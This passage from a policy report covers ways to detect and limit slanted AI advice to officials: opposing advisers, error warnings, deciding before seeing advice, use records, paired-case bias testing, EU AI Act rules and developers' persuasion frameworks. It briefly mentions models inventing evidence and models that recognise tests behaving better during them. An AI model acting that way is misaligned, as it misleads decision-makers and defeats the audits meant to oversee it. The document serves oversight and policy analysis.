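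### A second adviser who wants the opposite

In the earlier example, an adviser could get the minister to adopt 60 training programmes, although only 30 would work. Suppose she also hires a sceptic who wants her to adopt as few as possible. Both advisers know which programmes would work and must present their evidence honestly.

The promoter recommends its 60 programmes, and the sceptic then proves that one of them would work. Only 29 of the other 59 (49%) would work, so the minister rejects those 59 and adopts one programme instead of 60. The promoter would have done better to prove that each of the 30 good programmes would work. The sceptic could then say nothing honest against them, and the minister would adopt exactly those 30.

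*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) proves that advisers with directly opposed aims will typically reveal the whole truth in equilibrium, where neither could do better by changing its method. In 2017, Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica had shown that, whether or not the advisers' aims are opposed, competition does not reduce what the decision-maker learns if each adviser can add any further evidence to what the others reveal. Without that condition, the decision-maker can learn less. For example, an adviser who cannot see the files cannot correct a colleague who leaves something out when reporting on them.

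In a laboratory experiment reported in *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), two competing advisers revealed more information than a single adviser did, though they still didn't reveal everything. The person they advised also made more money.

The theory gives little support for just buying a second model from another company, because two models with the same slant are not competitors, and models often make the same mistakes. An assistant told to argue against the recommendation would fit the theory better, if it could read the original documents and not only the first assistant's summary. Language models can still break the theory's most important rule by inventing evidence, so the official or her staff would have to check the sources. She would also have to remember that an assistant told to object will find something wrong with a good programme too.

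### Making officials think first

Officials might also become more careful if someone reminds them that the adviser makes mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this kind of reminder with an imaginary disease. Participants judged from the colours of cells whether patients had the disease. They first had help from an AI system that consistently made one kind of error, and then classified more samples without it. Earlier work had shown that people keep making the system's mistakes after they no longer have its help. In the first experiment, university students copied fewer errors if they had read that the system was wrong 20% of the time than if they had read that it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing.

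But the warning only partly protected people. In the third experiment, people who were warned and had an AI system still made more errors than people who worked alone. The task was easy without help, so there was little to gain from using AI. An official facing 2,000 consultation responses has more to gain, but the result is a reason to doubt that a printed warning makes a biased assistant safe.

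A stronger measure is to make people decide before they see the advice. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this and similar designs in an experiment with 199 people. Participants who used these designs relied less on wrong recommendations than those who simply saw an explanation with each recommendation. They also liked the designs less, and an office can easily abandon a procedure that its staff find annoying. A regulator might have one member of staff read a hundred randomly chosen letters and write down the main arguments before anyone opens the AI summary.

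### Records, instructions and tests before purchase

A record of AI use would let outsiders examine advice that normally only one person sees. For an important decision, it could include the question an official asked, the documents she supplied, the version of the model and its full answer. An opponent of the decision could then repeat the question with the documents in a different order to see whether the answer changes. Records would make biased advice easier to discover and trace, but they wouldn't prevent it. No experiment seems to have measured how much they help.

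British government departments already have to publish records of certain algorithmic tools that affect the public. These records describe a tool in general, not what it told a minister on a particular day. Full records of conversations would include this, but an official who expects her questions to appear in a newspaper may stop asking the ones that reveal what she doesn't know, or may switch to her own phone. Delaying publication, or giving access only to auditors and courts, would reduce this problem.

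Publishing a model's instructions can help outsiders find the source of a slant. Because X publishes the instructions for Grok's post explanations, outside researchers were able to remove one sentence and see most of a slant on abortion disappear. But a slant can also come from a model's training, which the instructions don't show, so buyers also need to test the model's behaviour.

A government could test an assistant on pairs of cases that differ in one respect. It might submit the same memo on heater rules many times, half under a gas company's name and half under an environmental group's, and compare how often the assistant recommends the proposal. If the rates are near 50%, about 100 answers to each version give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 20 percentage points. Detecting a gap of 5 points with the same reliability takes nearly 1,600 answers to each version. A ministry could easily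 collect that many, but it would have to choose the right comparisons and repeat them after every update. A model that recognises tests may also behave better in them than in ordinary use.

A purchasing rule meant to remove slant from language models can also let a government introduce its own slant, because the government defines neutrality. President Trump's order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", signed in July 2025, tells American agencies to buy only models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and lets vendors comply partly by disclosing instructions or test results. The order also describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models should not favour. Publishing the test questions and answers would at least let the government's opponents object.

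### What European law covers

The European Union has detailed rules on AI and on political advertising, but they protect the public much better than consultations or official advice. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they also meet both of two further conditions, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur explains in *Prohibited practices*. The system must materially distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision", and it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban can apply even if nobody intended to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

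A chatbot that used accurate facts to turn residents against a heater rule would not break this law, though one that invented medical studies might. A prosecutor would have to connect the chatbot to significant harm, which would be very hard. They might need to show that the false studies changed opinions, that those opinions changed the board's vote and that people died from the extra pollution.

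Article 50 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. According to the law firm CMS, it requires providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless any reasonably well-informed person would realise it anyway. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is the kind of label that made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, which they ran in the week before the article took effect. The label is still useful to people who want to know what they are talking to, whether or not it changes their minds.

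Article 50 also requires providers to make AI-generated output identifiable, and requires those who publish deepfakes or certain AI-generated texts on matters of public interest to disclose that the material is AI-generated, according to CADE's *EU AI Act transparency obligations take effect on 2 August*. The duty for texts does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Generative systems on the market before August have until December 2, 2026 to add machine-readable marks, the trade site emailexpert reports. The Commission's guidelines on these rules are not binding, according to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*.

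Regulation (EU) 2024/900, most of which has applied since October 2025, comes closer to requiring disclosure of purpose. Political advertisements must carry a label and name their sponsor, and advertisers who use personal data to target people must explain how. The definition includes messages designed to influence legislation or regulation as well as elections, so it would cover a paid advertisement against a European heater fee. The regulation does not govern AI chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose applying the same reasoning to them.

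These rules mostly do not cover the other two routes. If a company gives its customers a tool that writes consultation responses, the rules do not clearly require the customers to tell the Commission that they used it. An official who opens an assistant already knows that it is an AI, so Article 50 tells her nothing new. Article 50 also doesn't require her to tell the board that an AI wrote the summary, and neither law requires vendors to test ordinary office assistants for political slant. The AI Act has stricter duties for systems intended to influence elections or referendums, but they do not apply yet and would not cover a regulator's vote.

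### What developers promise

Bengio and colleagues counted 12 AI companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These documents describe how each company will manage the risks of more capable models. Most such measures are voluntary, and companies can revise them at any time.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed their approaches to persuasion risk in opposite ways in 2025. OpenAI's original framework tracked persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks, and in 2024 the company rated GPT-4o's persuasive ability as "medium". The model's articles were not more persuasive than professional writers' overall, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories. It said it would address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations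 of misuse.

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and if that misuse could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. That November, the company reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold.

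A threshold commits a company to check each important new model, which a ban on campaigning does not. But a ban also applies to weak models, and a campaign that reaches enough people can do harm with a model far below any threshold for severe harm. Neither helps against someone who runs an open model on their own computer. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 and signed by both OpenAI and Google, partly reduces the difference between the companies. It names harmful manipulation, including manipulation of high-stakes decision-makers, as a risk that developers of the most advanced models should assess.

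These frameworks mainly cover what customers might do with a model. They protect much less against a company that slants its own assistant, because the same company writes the framework, runs the tests and decides which results to publish.
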